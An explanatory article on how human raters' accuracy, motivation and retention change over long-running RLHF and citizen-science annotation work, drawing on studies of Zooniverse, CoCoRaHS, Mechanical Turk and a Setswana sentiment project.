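# Keeping human raters accurate and motivated in long-running AI feedback work

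## How human ratings train AI models, and what can change over time

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI models on people's judgments of the models' outputs. Chatbot developers use it because nobody can write a formula for a helpful reply or a good short story, but most people can read two replies and say which is better. The *raters* who make these judgments are also called annotators, labelers, AI tutors and crowd workers, among other names.

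Some raters work for only an afternoon, but others do the same kind of task for weeks or months, and companies use their judgments both to train successive versions of a model and to test them. Anyone who relies on these judgments has reason to ask whether they are as good in the tenth week as in the first. Researchers have studied this surprisingly little. *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, by Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, found plenty of work on choosing what to ask raters and on learning from their replies, but little on the rating itself.

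### From a rater's choice to a trained model

Training usually has three steps, which Lambert (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first fine-tune a language model on examples of good answers. Raters then compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use these judgments, called *preference labels*, to fit a *reward model*, which predicts the answers people would prefer. Finally, they use the reward model's scores to train the language model further.

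*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chip maker NVIDIA collected more than 40,000 comparisons. For each one, a rater sees a conversation and two candidate replies from different models, then picks one of six verdicts, from the first reply being much better to the second being much better. Raters can't choose a tie, but they can mark both replies as invalid. They also write a sentence or two of justification, and may search the web but not ask a language model for help. Three to five raters judge each pair independently. The NVIDIA team then keeps the three verdicts closest to one another, discards the pair if those three lie more than two points apart on the scale, and otherwise averages them.

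Much of this detail usually disappears before training. Lambert's chapter on preference data notes that developers who collect verdicts on a fine scale still tend to reduce them to a binary record: this answer won, that one lost. The standard way to turn such records into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. The reward model gives each answer a single number, $r$, and the probability that answer A beats answer B is a logistic function of the difference between the two numbers:

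$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. Equal scores would give each a 50% chance. Adding ten points to both scores wouldn't change the chances, because the formula uses only the difference between the scores.

Training adjusts the reward model to reduce a penalty, $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B, and choosing B pushes the two scores about 2.7 times as strongly. An unexpected label therefore changes the reward model more than an expected one, whether the rater noticed a flaw the model had missed or clicked without reading.

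The formula has no term for who made the choice, or when. A label from a rater's first hour counts the same as one from the end of a long week, unless someone has recorded each label's rater and time and goes back to check.

Once the reward model is ready, the language model writes answers to a large number of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score well. This allows training on far more answers than the raters could score themselves. The updated language model then writes new answers for raters to compare, and the cycle repeats. This cycle is called the *feedback pipeline*. Meta's Llama 2 went through 14 stages of data collection, by Lambert's count.

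### Vendors, batches and the turn to experts

AI companies buy much of this work from outside vendors. In the arrangement Lambert describes, the buyer and vendor first agree on written instructions, which are often complicated and cover many edge cases. The data then arrive in weekly batches, over about six weeks for a contract worth about $500,000. The early weeks are for calibration, and buyers expect to discard more of the data from those weeks. By the fourth or fifth week, the new labels should be visibly improving the model.

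The standard raters apply changes during the contract, and the buyer wants it to. The items they rate change too, because labels help most when they compare answers from the current model or closely related ones. A team therefore can't collect all its comparisons a year ahead.

The kinds of people who work as raters are also changing. NVIDIA's project already asked for a relevant degree from raters who judged science answers and work experience from those who judged code. In September 2025, Elon Musk's xAI laid off at least 500 of the generalists who labelled data for its chatbot Grok and announced it would expand its specialist team tenfold, according to Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok*. But by June 2026, xAI had paused hiring specialists as well, Bloomberg Law reported in *Musk's xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026).

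AI companies have turned to experts partly because some work can't be checked automatically. A computer can test whether a piece of code runs, so models can get better at coding by trial and error, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement. Companies therefore pay professionals to write one, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 describes in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026). One contractor in the article, a former journalist identified by the pseudonym Katya, joined several hundred people on a project at the data company Mercor. They invented questions that a user might ask a chatbot, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail what made the answer ideal. A single task took hours. According to Fortune (2026), Mercor says it hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, at advertised rates from $10 an hour for bilingual experts to as much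 as $150 for experts in finance.

The industry calls such a list of criteria a rubric. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes how a developer can use one directly in training. A language model checks each new answer against the rubric, and the result serves as the reward, replacing a score learned from preference labels. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes rubrics and preference labels as the two dominant kinds of feedback for tasks where no program can verify the answer. It also notes a shortage of data in which the same experts gave both kinds of feedback on the same tasks, so it is hard to know whether a finding about raters who compare answers also holds for experts who write criteria. A vague criterion probably affects training more than a careless preference label does, because an automatic grader applies the criterion to every answer it scores with that rubric, while the label is one among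 thousands.

### Measuring quality without an answer key

In *Lecture 8*, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one from ChatGPT, and asks which is better. A rater could pick either without making a mistake. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a more everyday case, in which one user prefers a detailed answer that another finds too wordy. Even with factual prompts, a preference label records only that one answer was judged better than the other, and both may be wrong. Managers must therefore use indirect measures to tell whether their raters are still doing good work.

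The commonest is *agreement between raters*: how often different raters give the same item the same label. Two people who flip coins will agree on half of all pairs, so researchers often correct for chance. Cohen's kappa, a widely used correction, is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of agreements and $p_e$ the share that chance would produce. Two raters who agree on 80 pairs out of 100, where chance would give 50, have a kappa of 0.6. They have covered 60% of the distance between guessing and perfect agreement.

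Agreement figures need careful interpretation. For the NVIDIA data, Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.89, using a version that weighs large disagreements more heavily than small ones. That is very high, but they calculated it after removing outlying verdicts and the pairs on which raters disagreed most, so it doesn't measure how often raters disagreed before that filtering. In an older study by Ziegler and colleagues, which Kaufmann and colleagues cite, the researchers agreed with their hired raters on 38% of items in a sentiment task and 46% in a summary task. Each item offered four answers, so guessing would have given about 25%. On a small subset, the researchers agreed with one another only 60% of the time.

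High agreement among raters doesn't guarantee accurate labels. If every rater starts picking the longer answer out of habit, agreement will rise while the labels get worse.

*Repeat agreement*, also called test-retest reliability, is how often a rater gives the same item the same label on a second occasion. Measuring it doesn't require an answer key or a second rater. Low repeat agreement suggests that the rater's judgment is unstable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found frequent inconsistency when raters scored similar prompts. High repeat agreement doesn't prove that the judgment is sound, because a rater who always picks the answer on the left will score perfectly if the answers stay in the same positions.

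*Gold questions* are items with a known answer that a project mixes into the work to check the rater. They work well for tasks like labeling photographs of cats and trucks. For preference labels, the designer has to either choose pairs so lopsided that no attentive person could get them wrong or treat the research team's own verdicts as correct. A rater can pass every lopsided pair just by paying attention and still judge close pairs badly. Using the team's verdicts checks whether the rater judges as the team does, which is a reasonable thing for a company to want, but those verdicts are an unreliable answer key when the researchers agree with one another only 60% of the time.

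### Why the line on a quality chart falls

Suppose that agreement, or the share of correct gold questions, declines over two months. At least five different changes could produce the same line.

| Change | What happens | Comparison that would help expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Performance falls for a time because of continued work, and rest can reverse the fall | The same rater before and after a rest |
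| Satisficing | The rater does only as much as acceptance of the work requires | The same rater under stricter and looser checks |
| Drift | The standard of a rater, or of a group of raters, moves lastingly in one direction | Old items that rested raters judge again |
| Attrition | Raters leave, and different people supply the remaining labels | The full group against those who stayed throughout |
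| Harder items | The answers become more difficult to tell apart | A fixed set of items in every period |

The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. A break can help a tired rater, but not one whose standard has shifted. Retraining may restore that standard, but it will not help raters whose items have simply become harder.

Harder items are an especially plausible cause of falling agreement between raters in AI work, as the Bradley-Terry formula shows. Suppose two raters' choices follow the formula exactly. If one answer is 2 points better than the other, each rater picks it 88% of the time, and the two agree on 79% of such pairs. If the models then improve until the typical gap is half a point, each rater picks the better answer 62% of the time and they agree on only 53% of pairs, close to the 50% expected from random choices, although neither has become less careful. Kaufmann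 and colleagues point out that most labelling projects draw on a fixed data set, whereas RLHF takes its items from a model that keeps changing.

Attrition can also lower a group's average accuracy without any rater getting worse. Suppose half the labels come from people who get 95% of gold questions right and half from people who get 85%, for an average of 90%. If enough of the stronger raters leave that they supply only a quarter of the labels, the average drops to 87.5%. Paid raters often don't choose to leave. Katya's first project at Mercor stopped two days after she joined it. In an essay excerpted by Longreads, a screenwriter named Fowler counts seven projects that hired and dropped her between February and April 2026.

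A change of vendor could have a similar effect. In the NVIDIA data, raters from Scale AI mostly gave firm verdicts, while those from a second company, Translated, more often called one answer only slightly better. Wang and colleagues suspect that the vendors trained their raters differently, but the prompts also differed, which may explain the gap. A buyer who switched vendors halfway through a project might see an apparent shift in standards even if no individual rater had changed how they judged answers.

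Fatigue and satisficing are the hardest to tell apart by observing raters, because both can produce fast, shallow answers. A familiar sign of satisficing in surveys is straightlining, where a respondent repeatedly picks the same option regardless of the question. Survey researchers have also found that answers change markedly late in a long questionnaire. Kaufmann and colleagues looked for a measurement of fatigue in RLHF and found none.

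*Learning* has the opposite effect. Raters usually start out unfamiliar with a task and then see many similar items, so their work may improve for some time before anything makes it worse. A flat line on the chart can therefore hide both improvement and decline. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) follows individual raters through CIFAR-10H, a data set for which 2,571 crowd workers each sorted 200 small photographs, with ten attention checks. One rater improved over the first images, stayed almost perfect for most of the session, declined in the second half and then partly recovered. The partial recovery fits fatigue better than a lasting change of standard, but one curve is not enough to be sure. The researchers chose this rater and two others for the clear shape of their curves, so this rater is not typical. Average accuracy across all the workers was 94.9%.

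The paper calls all such changes drift, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* likewise describes annotator drift as labels that change over time. This usage is common, but it covers everything in the table, so it is too broad to help in choosing a remedy.

How much this harms a model depends partly on whether raters change in the same way. Independent errors tend to cancel out over thousands of labels. But *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that working conditions shift many raters in the same direction. If so, averaging would not remove the error, and the reward model could learn it as if it were a real preference.

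### What citizen science can and cannot lend

To tell these changes apart, researchers need long records of who labelled what and when, preferably with many people judging the same items, but AI companies rarely publish them. As of 2026, Lambert knew of no open model whose makers had released all of its human preference data along with the collection method. Even a large public release can have too few verdicts per rater to trace a person's decline over months. NVIDIA's 40,000 comparisons, for example, came from more than 6,400 raters, or roughly 20 to 30 verdicts each, not counting the pairs that the team discarded.

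Records from citizen science projects can help to separate the five explanations. In these projects, members of the public help researchers sort or transcribe material, for instance by classifying galaxies in telescope images or copying weather readings from old ships' logs. Some projects have run for years, with time-stamped records of each volunteer's work and many volunteers labelling the same image. The images come from an archive, so good work by the volunteers does not make later images harder. This rules out increasing task difficulty as an explanation almost immediately.

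Unlike paid raters, the volunteers receive no money and can leave whenever they like. A bored volunteer will probably quit, while a bored rater who needs the income has a reason to stay and hurry. The same loss of interest may then appear as attrition in a volunteer project and as satisficing, or doing just enough to get by, in a paid one. A finding that volunteers who stay remain accurate is therefore limited evidence that paid raters who can't afford to quit will also remain accurate.

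Volunteers also mostly judge facts, such as whether a galaxy has spiral arms. These questions have a right answer even when the image is too blurred to show it, and an expert can usually check the label. A rater's idea of a good answer to a prompt, however, can change without becoming false, so results about attention over a long session should apply to AI rating better than results about standards.

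Volunteers have occasionally done AI feedback work. In the 2023 Open Assistant project, they wrote and ranked chatbot replies. Wang and colleagues rate the resulting data as low quality and attribute this to the use of volunteers with limited quality controls. Their explanation leaves open how the same volunteers would have done under stricter controls.

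## Activity logs from volunteer projects: who stays and who leaves

The time-stamped logs of citizen science projects show who took part, how often and for how long, so they are a good source of data on attrition. They don't measure the quality of the work.

### A small group does most of the work

In 2010 Zooniverse, a website that hosts citizen science projects in many fields, opened seven new ones. *Crowd science user contribution patterns and their implications* (Sauermann and Franzoni, 2015) analysed the first 180 days of each. The projects attracted 100,386 participants (anyone who joined two projects is counted twice), who contributed 129,540 hours of work. At $12 an hour, a typical wage for an American undergraduate research assistant, that work would have cost about $1.55 million.

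On average, only 27% of participants returned to a project for a second day, with a range from 17% to 40%. The true figure is probably a little higher, because someone who joined on day 179 had almost no time to return before the observation period ended. Those who did return made about 85% of the classifications, Zooniverse's term for single pieces of completed work.

Even the committed volunteers visited less often over time. Among the about 4% of participants who were active on at least seven days, the average break grew from 5.2 days between the first and second visits to 8.3 days between the sixth and seventh. Average time per active day ranged from 7 to 26 minutes, depending on the project. Fatigue over a long working day had little chance to appear in such short periods, so an AI company can learn more from these logs about how raters drop out than about how they tire.

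Newcomers only partly replaced the people who left. Volunteers who joined in a project's first week made up 22% of its participants and gave 33% of the hours, but their activity fell quickly, and total activity tended to fall with it. Publicity interrupted the decline. Planet Hunters, in which volunteers look for planets around other stars, had a spike around day 120, when *Time* ran an article about it. Some spikes came mainly from new volunteers, while others also included returning ones. Either way, the people who labeled in a project's sixth month were a rather different group from those who labeled in its first.

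Sauermann and Franzoni also found that the most active tenth of volunteers worked faster than the rest in six of the seven projects, taking 14% less time per classification on average. These volunteers were generally no faster on their first day, so the researchers attribute the difference to learning. That is plausible, but they measured time, not accuracy, and a volunteer who had begun to skim would also have become faster.

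### Measuring inequality

Sauermann and Franzoni used a *Lorenz curve*, a tool from the study of incomes, to describe how unevenly volunteers shared the work. For each share of volunteers, counting up from the least active, the curve shows the share of the work they did. If everyone did the same amount, the curve would be a straight diagonal. If a few people did nearly everything, it would run along the bottom of the chart and rise steeply at the end.

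The *Gini coefficient* turns the curve into a single number. It is the area between the diagonal and the curve, divided by the whole area under the diagonal:

$$G = 1 - 2\int_0^1 L(p)\,dp$$

Here $L(p)$ is the share of the work done by the least active fraction $p$ of the volunteers. Perfect equality gives 0, and a project where one person out of a great many did everything would be close to 1.

In the seven projects, the most active 10% of volunteers supplied between 71% and 88% of the classifications, or 79% on average. If the work had been split equally within that group and equally among everyone else, the Gini coefficient would have been 0.69. The actual average was 0.85, because the work was also very uneven within each group. In earlier studies that Sauermann and Franzoni cite, the coefficient was 0.75 to 0.79 for open-source software development and 0.92 or more for Wikipedia.

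A Gini coefficient depends only on each person's total, so a volunteer who classified 1,000 galaxies in one weekend counts the same as one who did ten a week for two years. That difference matters when studying drift or attrition, and detecting it requires a measure that also accounts for when each person worked.

### Types of volunteer

Ponciano and Brasileiro (2015), in *Finding Volunteers' Engagement Profiles in Human Computation for Citizen Science Projects*, used four such measures on nearly two years or more of logs from two Zooniverse projects, Galaxy Zoo and The Milky Way Project:

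- the share of days on which a volunteer was active, between the first active day and the last
- the average time spent on an active day
- the length of the volunteer's stay, as a share of the time left in the project when they joined
- how much the gaps between active days varied

A clustering algorithm, which groups people with similar scores, then sorted the volunteers into five profiles.

| Profile | Typical pattern |
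|---|---|
| Hardworking | Active on most days and at regular intervals, but soon gone |
| Spasmodic | Intense, irregular activity within a short period |
| Persistent | A long stay with few active days |
| Lasting | Like persistent, but with a shorter stay |
| Moderate | In between on every measure |

Persistent volunteers, who worked occasionally over a long period, were only 13% of the people in The Milky Way Project and 16% in Galaxy Zoo, but they contributed the largest share of the total working time, at 40% and 46%. A manager who removed everyone who was inactive for a few weeks would lose some of them. But a rater in an AI project who returns after a month away may not know that the instructions have changed.

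The profiles are useful shorthand, but their names can mislead. By the paper's formulas, a volunteer who worked on two consecutive days and never returned would have a perfect activity ratio, which is the mark of a hardworking volunteer. The clusters also overlap considerably. They scored 0.51 and 0.53 on a standard measure of how cleanly groups separate, where 0.51 is the minimum for a "reasonable" structure. Ponciano and Brasileiro excluded everyone who was active on only one day, so the percentages describe people who had come back at least once.

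Volunteers who stop for months may later return, which makes it harder to tell who has left. Luczak-Roesch, Tinati and colleagues (2014), in *Why Won't Aliens Talk to Us?*, studied 250,071 users of ten Zooniverse projects. Among the most active users, some contributed steadily, some stopped for good, and others alternated between months of work and months of inactivity.

Hands-on projects, in which volunteers go out and measure something, also include dabblers, steady volunteers and enthusiasts, though the proportions may differ. *Modeling intrinsic factors of inclusive engagement in citizen science* cites research by Parrish and colleagues that links online classification in particular to short involvement. One of the largest hands-on projects, the Community Collaborative Rain, Hail and Snow Network (CoCoRaHS), asks volunteers across North America to read a rain gauge every day and report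 the amount, even when it is zero. In their first month, 39% of those who sign up report nothing and 5% report every day.

### Counting people who have not left yet

*Survival analysis*, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients live, can also estimate how long volunteers typically stay. It counts volunteers who are still active when the records stop as having stayed at least until then. Averaging only the stays that have ended gives too low an answer, because it leaves out these volunteers, who include many of those who stay longest. Treating their last recorded day as the day they left also makes the estimate too low.

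Suppose ten raters start a project. Two leave in the first week, so 80% remain. Two of the remaining eight joined only a week before the records end, so their second week isn't recorded. Three of the other six leave during their second week, so 50% of those six remain. The estimated share of raters who stay for two weeks is 50% of 80%, or 40%.

The two late joiners count towards the first week, where there is information about them, and then drop out of the calculation. Statisticians call their records *censored*. Counting them as people who stayed both weeks would give 50%, which is too high. Deleting them altogether would give 37.5%, because it throws away the fact that they got through the first week. In general, if $n_i$ people are under observation in period $i$ and $d_i$ of them leave, the estimated share still present after period $t$ is

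$$S(t) = \prod_{i=1}^{t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

This is the Kaplan-Meier estimate. It assumes that people with censored records would have left at the same rate as everyone else, which is reasonable if their records stop only because the study ended. It also suits the case of Katya, the Mercor contractor whose project closed two days after she joined. She didn't leave, so her record is censored on day two. But if a company ends the contracts of its least motivated raters first, the assumption fails, and the estimate will overstate how long raters would choose to stay.

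Sheppard (2017), in *Managing Data Quality in Observational Citizen Science*, applied the method to about 54,000 CoCoRaHS accounts. Volunteers don't announce that they are quitting, so Sheppard counted anyone who sent nothing for a year as having left on the day of their last report. About 8% of those counted as leavers later came back. A shorter cutoff would have wrongly counted more volunteers as leavers, since many take a break every winter when the gauge fills with snow.

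Half of the volunteers had left by the end of their first year, including the 28% who never sent a report. Among those who did start, roughly 31% left within a year. Retention was far better than in the Zooniverse projects, where most people didn't return for a second day. The comparison is loose, but setting up a rain gauge in the garden takes more commitment than clicking on a picture of a galaxy. People who already had a gauge when they signed up also stayed considerably longer than those who didn't.

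Sheppard then found that age was one of the strongest predictors of a long stay. The median stay was 13 days for volunteers aged 19 or 20 and more than three years for those aged 69 or 70. Only about 30% of volunteers gave their age, but the pattern held when Sheppard analysed those people alone. The weather mattered less. Volunteers in rainier places left slightly sooner, even though they had more to measure. After adjusting for differences between states, Sheppard found that volunteers with more freezing days stayed slightly longer, even though melting snow to measure it is extra work.

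Early activity was an even better guide to how long volunteers would stay. Volunteers who sent eleven more reports in their first month, a difference of about one standard deviation, left at roughly half the rate at any later time. Those who reported on all of their first 30 days typically stayed for 5.4 years. Part of this link is built into the calculation, because someone who leaves in the first week can't send 30 reports. Pressing volunteers to do more at the start also might not keep them longer, since keen volunteers may both do more early on and stay longer.

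### How departures change quality

In the Dutch project "Yes, I do!", volunteers transcribed more than 90,000 handwritten marriage registrations from Amsterdam, some four centuries old. De Moor, Rijpma and Prats López (2019) report in *Dynamics of Engagement in Citizen Science* that 521 people registered, 182 transcribed at least one page, and 21 of those did 91% of the work. The Gini coefficient, which measures how unequally the work was divided, was 0.91.

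Experienced checkers corrected every entry, so the researchers could compare each volunteer's version with the final one. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, average accuracy rose from 0.86 in the first month to 0.93 in the second. Many volunteers improved, but De Moor and colleagues found that part of the rise came from less accurate volunteers leaving.

The size of this effect depends on how much of the work shifts between raters. If the earlier example had just one rater who is right 95% of the time and one who is right 85% of the time, cutting the better rater's share of the labels from 80% to 20% would lower the pool's accuracy from 93% to 87% and nearly double its error rate. The drop equals the change in the better rater's share (60 percentage points) multiplied by the gap in accuracy between the two raters (10 points). Turnover therefore matters little when everyone is about equally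 good, but a great deal when a few excellent raters do most of the work.

The same arithmetic can hide a decline. Suppose the two raters start at 95% and 85% accuracy and each do half of the labels, which gives an average of 90%. Both then get worse by three points, to 92% and 82%, while the better rater's share grows to 80%. The pool's accuracy is still 90%. Volunteer projects are particularly prone to this error because a small core tends to take over the work as others leave, and in "Yes, I do!" the core was generally more accurate than the rest. To detect the decline, a manager has to track each rater separately or recalculate each period's average as if every rater had kept their original share.

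### Volunteers who rated chatbot answers

Do volunteers who produce preference labels behave like those who classify galaxies? *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) names two large projects that collected these labels from the public. One is Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare replies from two anonymous models. The other is OpenAssistant, which the German non-profit LAION started in 2022 to try to build an open alternative to ChatGPT.

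*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 people took part in OpenAssistant and completed over 625,000 tasks. Volunteers wrote prompts, replied as the assistant, labelled messages for quality and ranked replies to the same prompt. The organisers expected people to leave, so they split each conversation into single steps that different volunteers could complete, which meant that one person leaving could spoil at most one step.

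Volunteers did more of what they enjoyed. Writing opening prompts was so popular that the organisers had to hold a lottery to decide which ones to continue. When they published the data, 52,159 of the 66,497 conversations were prompts still waiting in the lottery, and only 10,968 were complete. A company that pays its raters can also assign them the tasks they enjoy less.

A small number of "power users" also contributed a large part of the data. Kilcher and colleagues warn that these users' values and interests are probably over-represented. Among the 270 contributors who answered a survey, 89% identified as male and the median age was 26.

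Unequal participation matters more in AI feedback than in astronomy, because preferences differ from person to person and standard reward model training gives each label equal weight, however many come from the same person. For example, the most active tenth of raters might supply 79% of the labels, as in the Zooniverse projects, and pick the longer answer 70% of the time, while everyone else picks it half the time. The average rater would then choose the longer answer 52% of the time, but 66% of the labels would favour it. If some of the most active raters left, the labels would shift towards shorter answers, and a developer might mistake this for a change in what people want.

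OpenAssistant automatically removed a message when several users marked it as spam, and moderators reviewed messages users flagged for problems such as hate speech or personal information. Contributors earned points and places on leaderboards, and could lose points if others voted their answers down. Moderators also had a private "Trollboard" listing the users with the most complaints against them. These measures are better suited to catching spam and abuse than to catching volunteers who rank replies without reading them properly. For the rankings, the organisers relied mainly on having several people rank the same replies and combining the results with a voting method.

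The quality of the rankings is hard to judge from the resulting models. Reinforcement learning improved OpenAssistant's models on some tests but not on others. Kilcher and colleagues suspect this is partly because the volunteers ranked replies written by people, whereas reward models usually learn from replies written by the model being trained.

The project closed in October 2023. Kilcher announced that other teams were already using the data, but that the organisers could no longer justify the effort of running the infrastructure and moderation (Willison, *OpenAssistant is Completed*). So the stated reason was the organisers' workload, not a shortage of volunteers. LAION released a final version of the dataset, oasst2.

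### Why people leave

A log shows when a person last contributed but not why they stopped, which could be because of boredom, a new job, a broken rain gauge or a move to another project. Sauermann and Franzoni recorded activity separately for each project, so a volunteer who switched from classifying galaxies to looking for planets would look like someone who had quit. Volunteers' own accounts can help explain some departures, but the motives that attract people may not be the ones that keep them. *Citizen scientists* (2024), a study of an agricultural project, found that volunteers' motives had no discernible influence on whether they continued. It cites earlier research in which lack of time and fading interest were often the main reasons for dropping out.

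A pattern in a log can have several explanations. In "Yes, I do!", weekly entries fell from more than 2,000 in the spring of 2014 to fewer than 1,000 in September. De Moor and colleagues noticed that entries dropped as volunteers waited longer for their work to be checked and awarded points, and recovered when the checkers caught up. They suspect that the delay discouraged people. That may well be right, but the decline also spanned the summer holidays, and there was no comparison group whose work was checked promptly. Separating the effect of the delay from that of the holidays would require an experiment that randomly assigned volunteers to shorter or longer waits.

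In paid projects, an activity log doesn't show whether a rater stopped because they resigned, were dismissed or ran out of tasks. An AI company usually knows the reason and could record it next to the date of the rater's last label. Its analysts could then count only resignations as raters choosing to leave, and check separately whether dismissed raters had been less accurate than those the company kept.

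## Records of label quality over weeks and years

An activity log can show how long a rater stayed, but not whether the quality of their work changed. Measuring that requires labels from the start and end of the rater's stay and some way of checking them. The largest study of this kind found almost no decline. Smaller ones found a good deal of change, some of it improvement.

### Nine million labels from paid raters

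*A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) analysed about nine million labels from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The raters were helping build a data set of photographs for training image recognition. Some described parts of a photograph in a short phrase, some wrote and answered questions about a photograph, and some checked those questions and answers. The descriptions took nine months to collect, and the other two jobs took three months each. As in the volunteer projects, a small group did most of the work, with the busiest fifth of raters completing about 90% of the tasks. The busiest 1% of description writers each worked the equivalent of about 45 eight-hour days.

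Because some raters did many more tasks than others, the researchers measured time as a share of each person's total tasks. For someone who did 200 tasks, the halfway point was the 100th. The researchers followed only raters who completed at least 100 tasks, which took five to seven hours.

| Job | Raters followed | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
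| Writing questions and answers | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking questions and answers | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Individual raters' accuracy was also steady, moving up or down by only about three points on average. Raters who did the checking became about 25% faster, from 4.5 seconds per item to under 3.4.

The writing became slightly more repetitive. Hata and colleagues measured the share of distinct two-word sequences across each rater's consecutive tasks, which fell from 82% to 78% for descriptions and from 61% to 54% for questions. A few raters eventually reused sentences that would fit almost any picture. The researchers classed about 7% of description writers and 2% of question writers as satisficers. These percentages are rough because the cut-off depended on how varied the most varied writer was.

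The recycled sentences were true, so they counted as accurate. An AI company could have the same problem with the reasons raters write for their preference labels. A rater could write "clearer and better organised" under every comparison, and each reason would be hard to fault on its own.

A description or question counted as accurate if most of the other raters who voted on it judged it to be true. This measure misses a decline if all the raters' standards slip together. Hata and colleagues therefore judged 1,000 items themselves and matched the majority on 98.2% of them. They also sent 15,000 items to three new raters six months later, and the new majority matched the old one 99.3% of the time. That result makes a general decline in standards seem unlikely, at least for plain questions about what a photograph shows.

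The measure is weaker for the checking job, where accuracy meant how often a rater's vote matched the majority of three votes, presumably including the rater's own. If the other two voters were each right 90% of the time, a rater whose accuracy fell ten points, from 90% to 80%, would go from matching the majority 91% of the time to 83%, a drop of only eight points.

The 100-task cut-off matters more. Raters above it supplied 94.5% of the descriptions, but only about two-thirds of the checks. Someone who got bored after 60 tasks, rushed through ten more and quit isn't in the results. The curves follow each included rater to their last task, so the cut-off doesn't hide late decline among those who stayed. But each point on a curve mixes morning and evening work, so tiredness at the end of a long day would hardly show. The study is much better evidence against a decline over weeks than against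 fatigue within a sitting.

If raters are this steady, a manager can learn a lot from their first few tasks. Hata and colleagues used raters' first five question-writing tasks to predict their accuracy in the last tenth of their work. The predictions were off by 3.4 points on average, compared with 6.9 points for guessing the group average for everyone. Using the first 200 tasks and a curve that allowed for early learning reduced the error to 1.4 points. That figure makes the method look more accurate than it is, because for anyone who did little more than 200 tasks, the first 200 include most of the last tenth.

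### What a stricter threshold changed

Raters' accuracy may hold steady because they work out how much quality they need to get paid and deliver exactly that much. If so, the quality of their work should rise and fall with the standard they have to meet.

Hata and colleagues tested this with 1,134 new raters. Each task had 58 image descriptions to mark as right or wrong, three of which were gold questions. The project accepted a task if the rater's score over their last 30 gold questions met a threshold. The researchers randomly assigned each rater a threshold of 96% or 70%. Within each group, some raters could see their score and the threshold, while others learned only whether the project had accepted their work.

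| Threshold | Could raters see their score? | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | Yes | 95.2% |
| 96% | No | 94.2% |
| 70% | Yes | 93.6% |
| 70% | No | 93.3% |

The differences weren't statistically significant. Raters who knew that 70% would do still got about 94% of the gold questions right.

The threshold did affect who stayed. Of the 267 raters who could see that they needed 96%, 200 stopped once their score fell below it. Among raters who could see that they needed only 70%, almost everyone whose score fell below 96% kept working, and many got back above it.

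The strict threshold allowed only one mistake in 30 gold questions. A rater who gets 94% of gold questions right would fall below it about 54% of the time, and a rater who gets 99% right would do so about 4% of the time. A company with such a rule would lose most of its ordinary raters and keep its best ones, so its average quality would rise even if nobody changed how they worked.

Some selection of this kind should have helped the strict groups in this experiment too, because the accuracy comparison covered only raters who did more than five tasks, and some of the weaker ones had probably left by then. The strict groups were still only slightly more accurate, which makes it less likely that the threshold pushed people to try harder.

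The experiment is weaker evidence about long-running work, because raters did only about ten tasks each on average, which took some 40 minutes. The gold questions were also very easy. One asked whether "a very tall sailboat" described a picture of a woman in a white dress. Such questions tested whether raters were paying attention, not how well they handled close cases. Raters on Mechanical Turk also carry an approval record from job to job, and this project required a rate of at least 95%, so they had good reason to avoid rejections whatever the experiment's own threshold was. Contractors whose records end with the contract have less reason to avoid them.

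### Three students and 3,565 tweets

Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, found the opposite pattern in a much smaller project. Three undergraduates, all native speakers of Setswana, a language of South Africa and Botswana, labelled tweets in that language as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After a short training round, each labelled the same seven batches of 500 tweets between mid-March and late May.

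The students' agreement fell from a kappa of 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. This version of kappa sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of labels, here 20%, so two students gave the same label 94% of the time in the first batch and 68% in the seventh. The steepest drop was from 0.82 in the fourth batch to 0.64 in the fifth. Kappa for the whole project was 0.76, which counts as "excellent" by the usual convention, so a team that calculated only the overall figure would have missed the decline.

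Abdulmumin and colleagues add that agreement also fell from batch to batch in an earlier project in Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá, but nobody had looked into why. They examined several possible causes.

Difficulty was one possible explanation for the disagreement. Raters disagreed about as much on short tweets as on long ones, and about as much on tweets that a computer program easily identified as Setswana as on those it had trouble with. These are weak tests of difficulty, because a short tweet in clear Setswana can still be sarcastic. Most disagreements were over whether a tweet was negative or neutral, which can be hard to judge because Setswana speakers often express political criticism indirectly.

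Speed didn't explain the fall either. The typical time between labels dropped from about 20 seconds in training to under nine by the sixth batch. But the biggest speed-up came in the second batch, while agreement was still high, and the students spent about as long on tweets they disagreed about as on those they agreed about. Hata and colleagues' raters had also sped up without losing accuracy, so treating speed alone as a warning sign would raise many false alarms.

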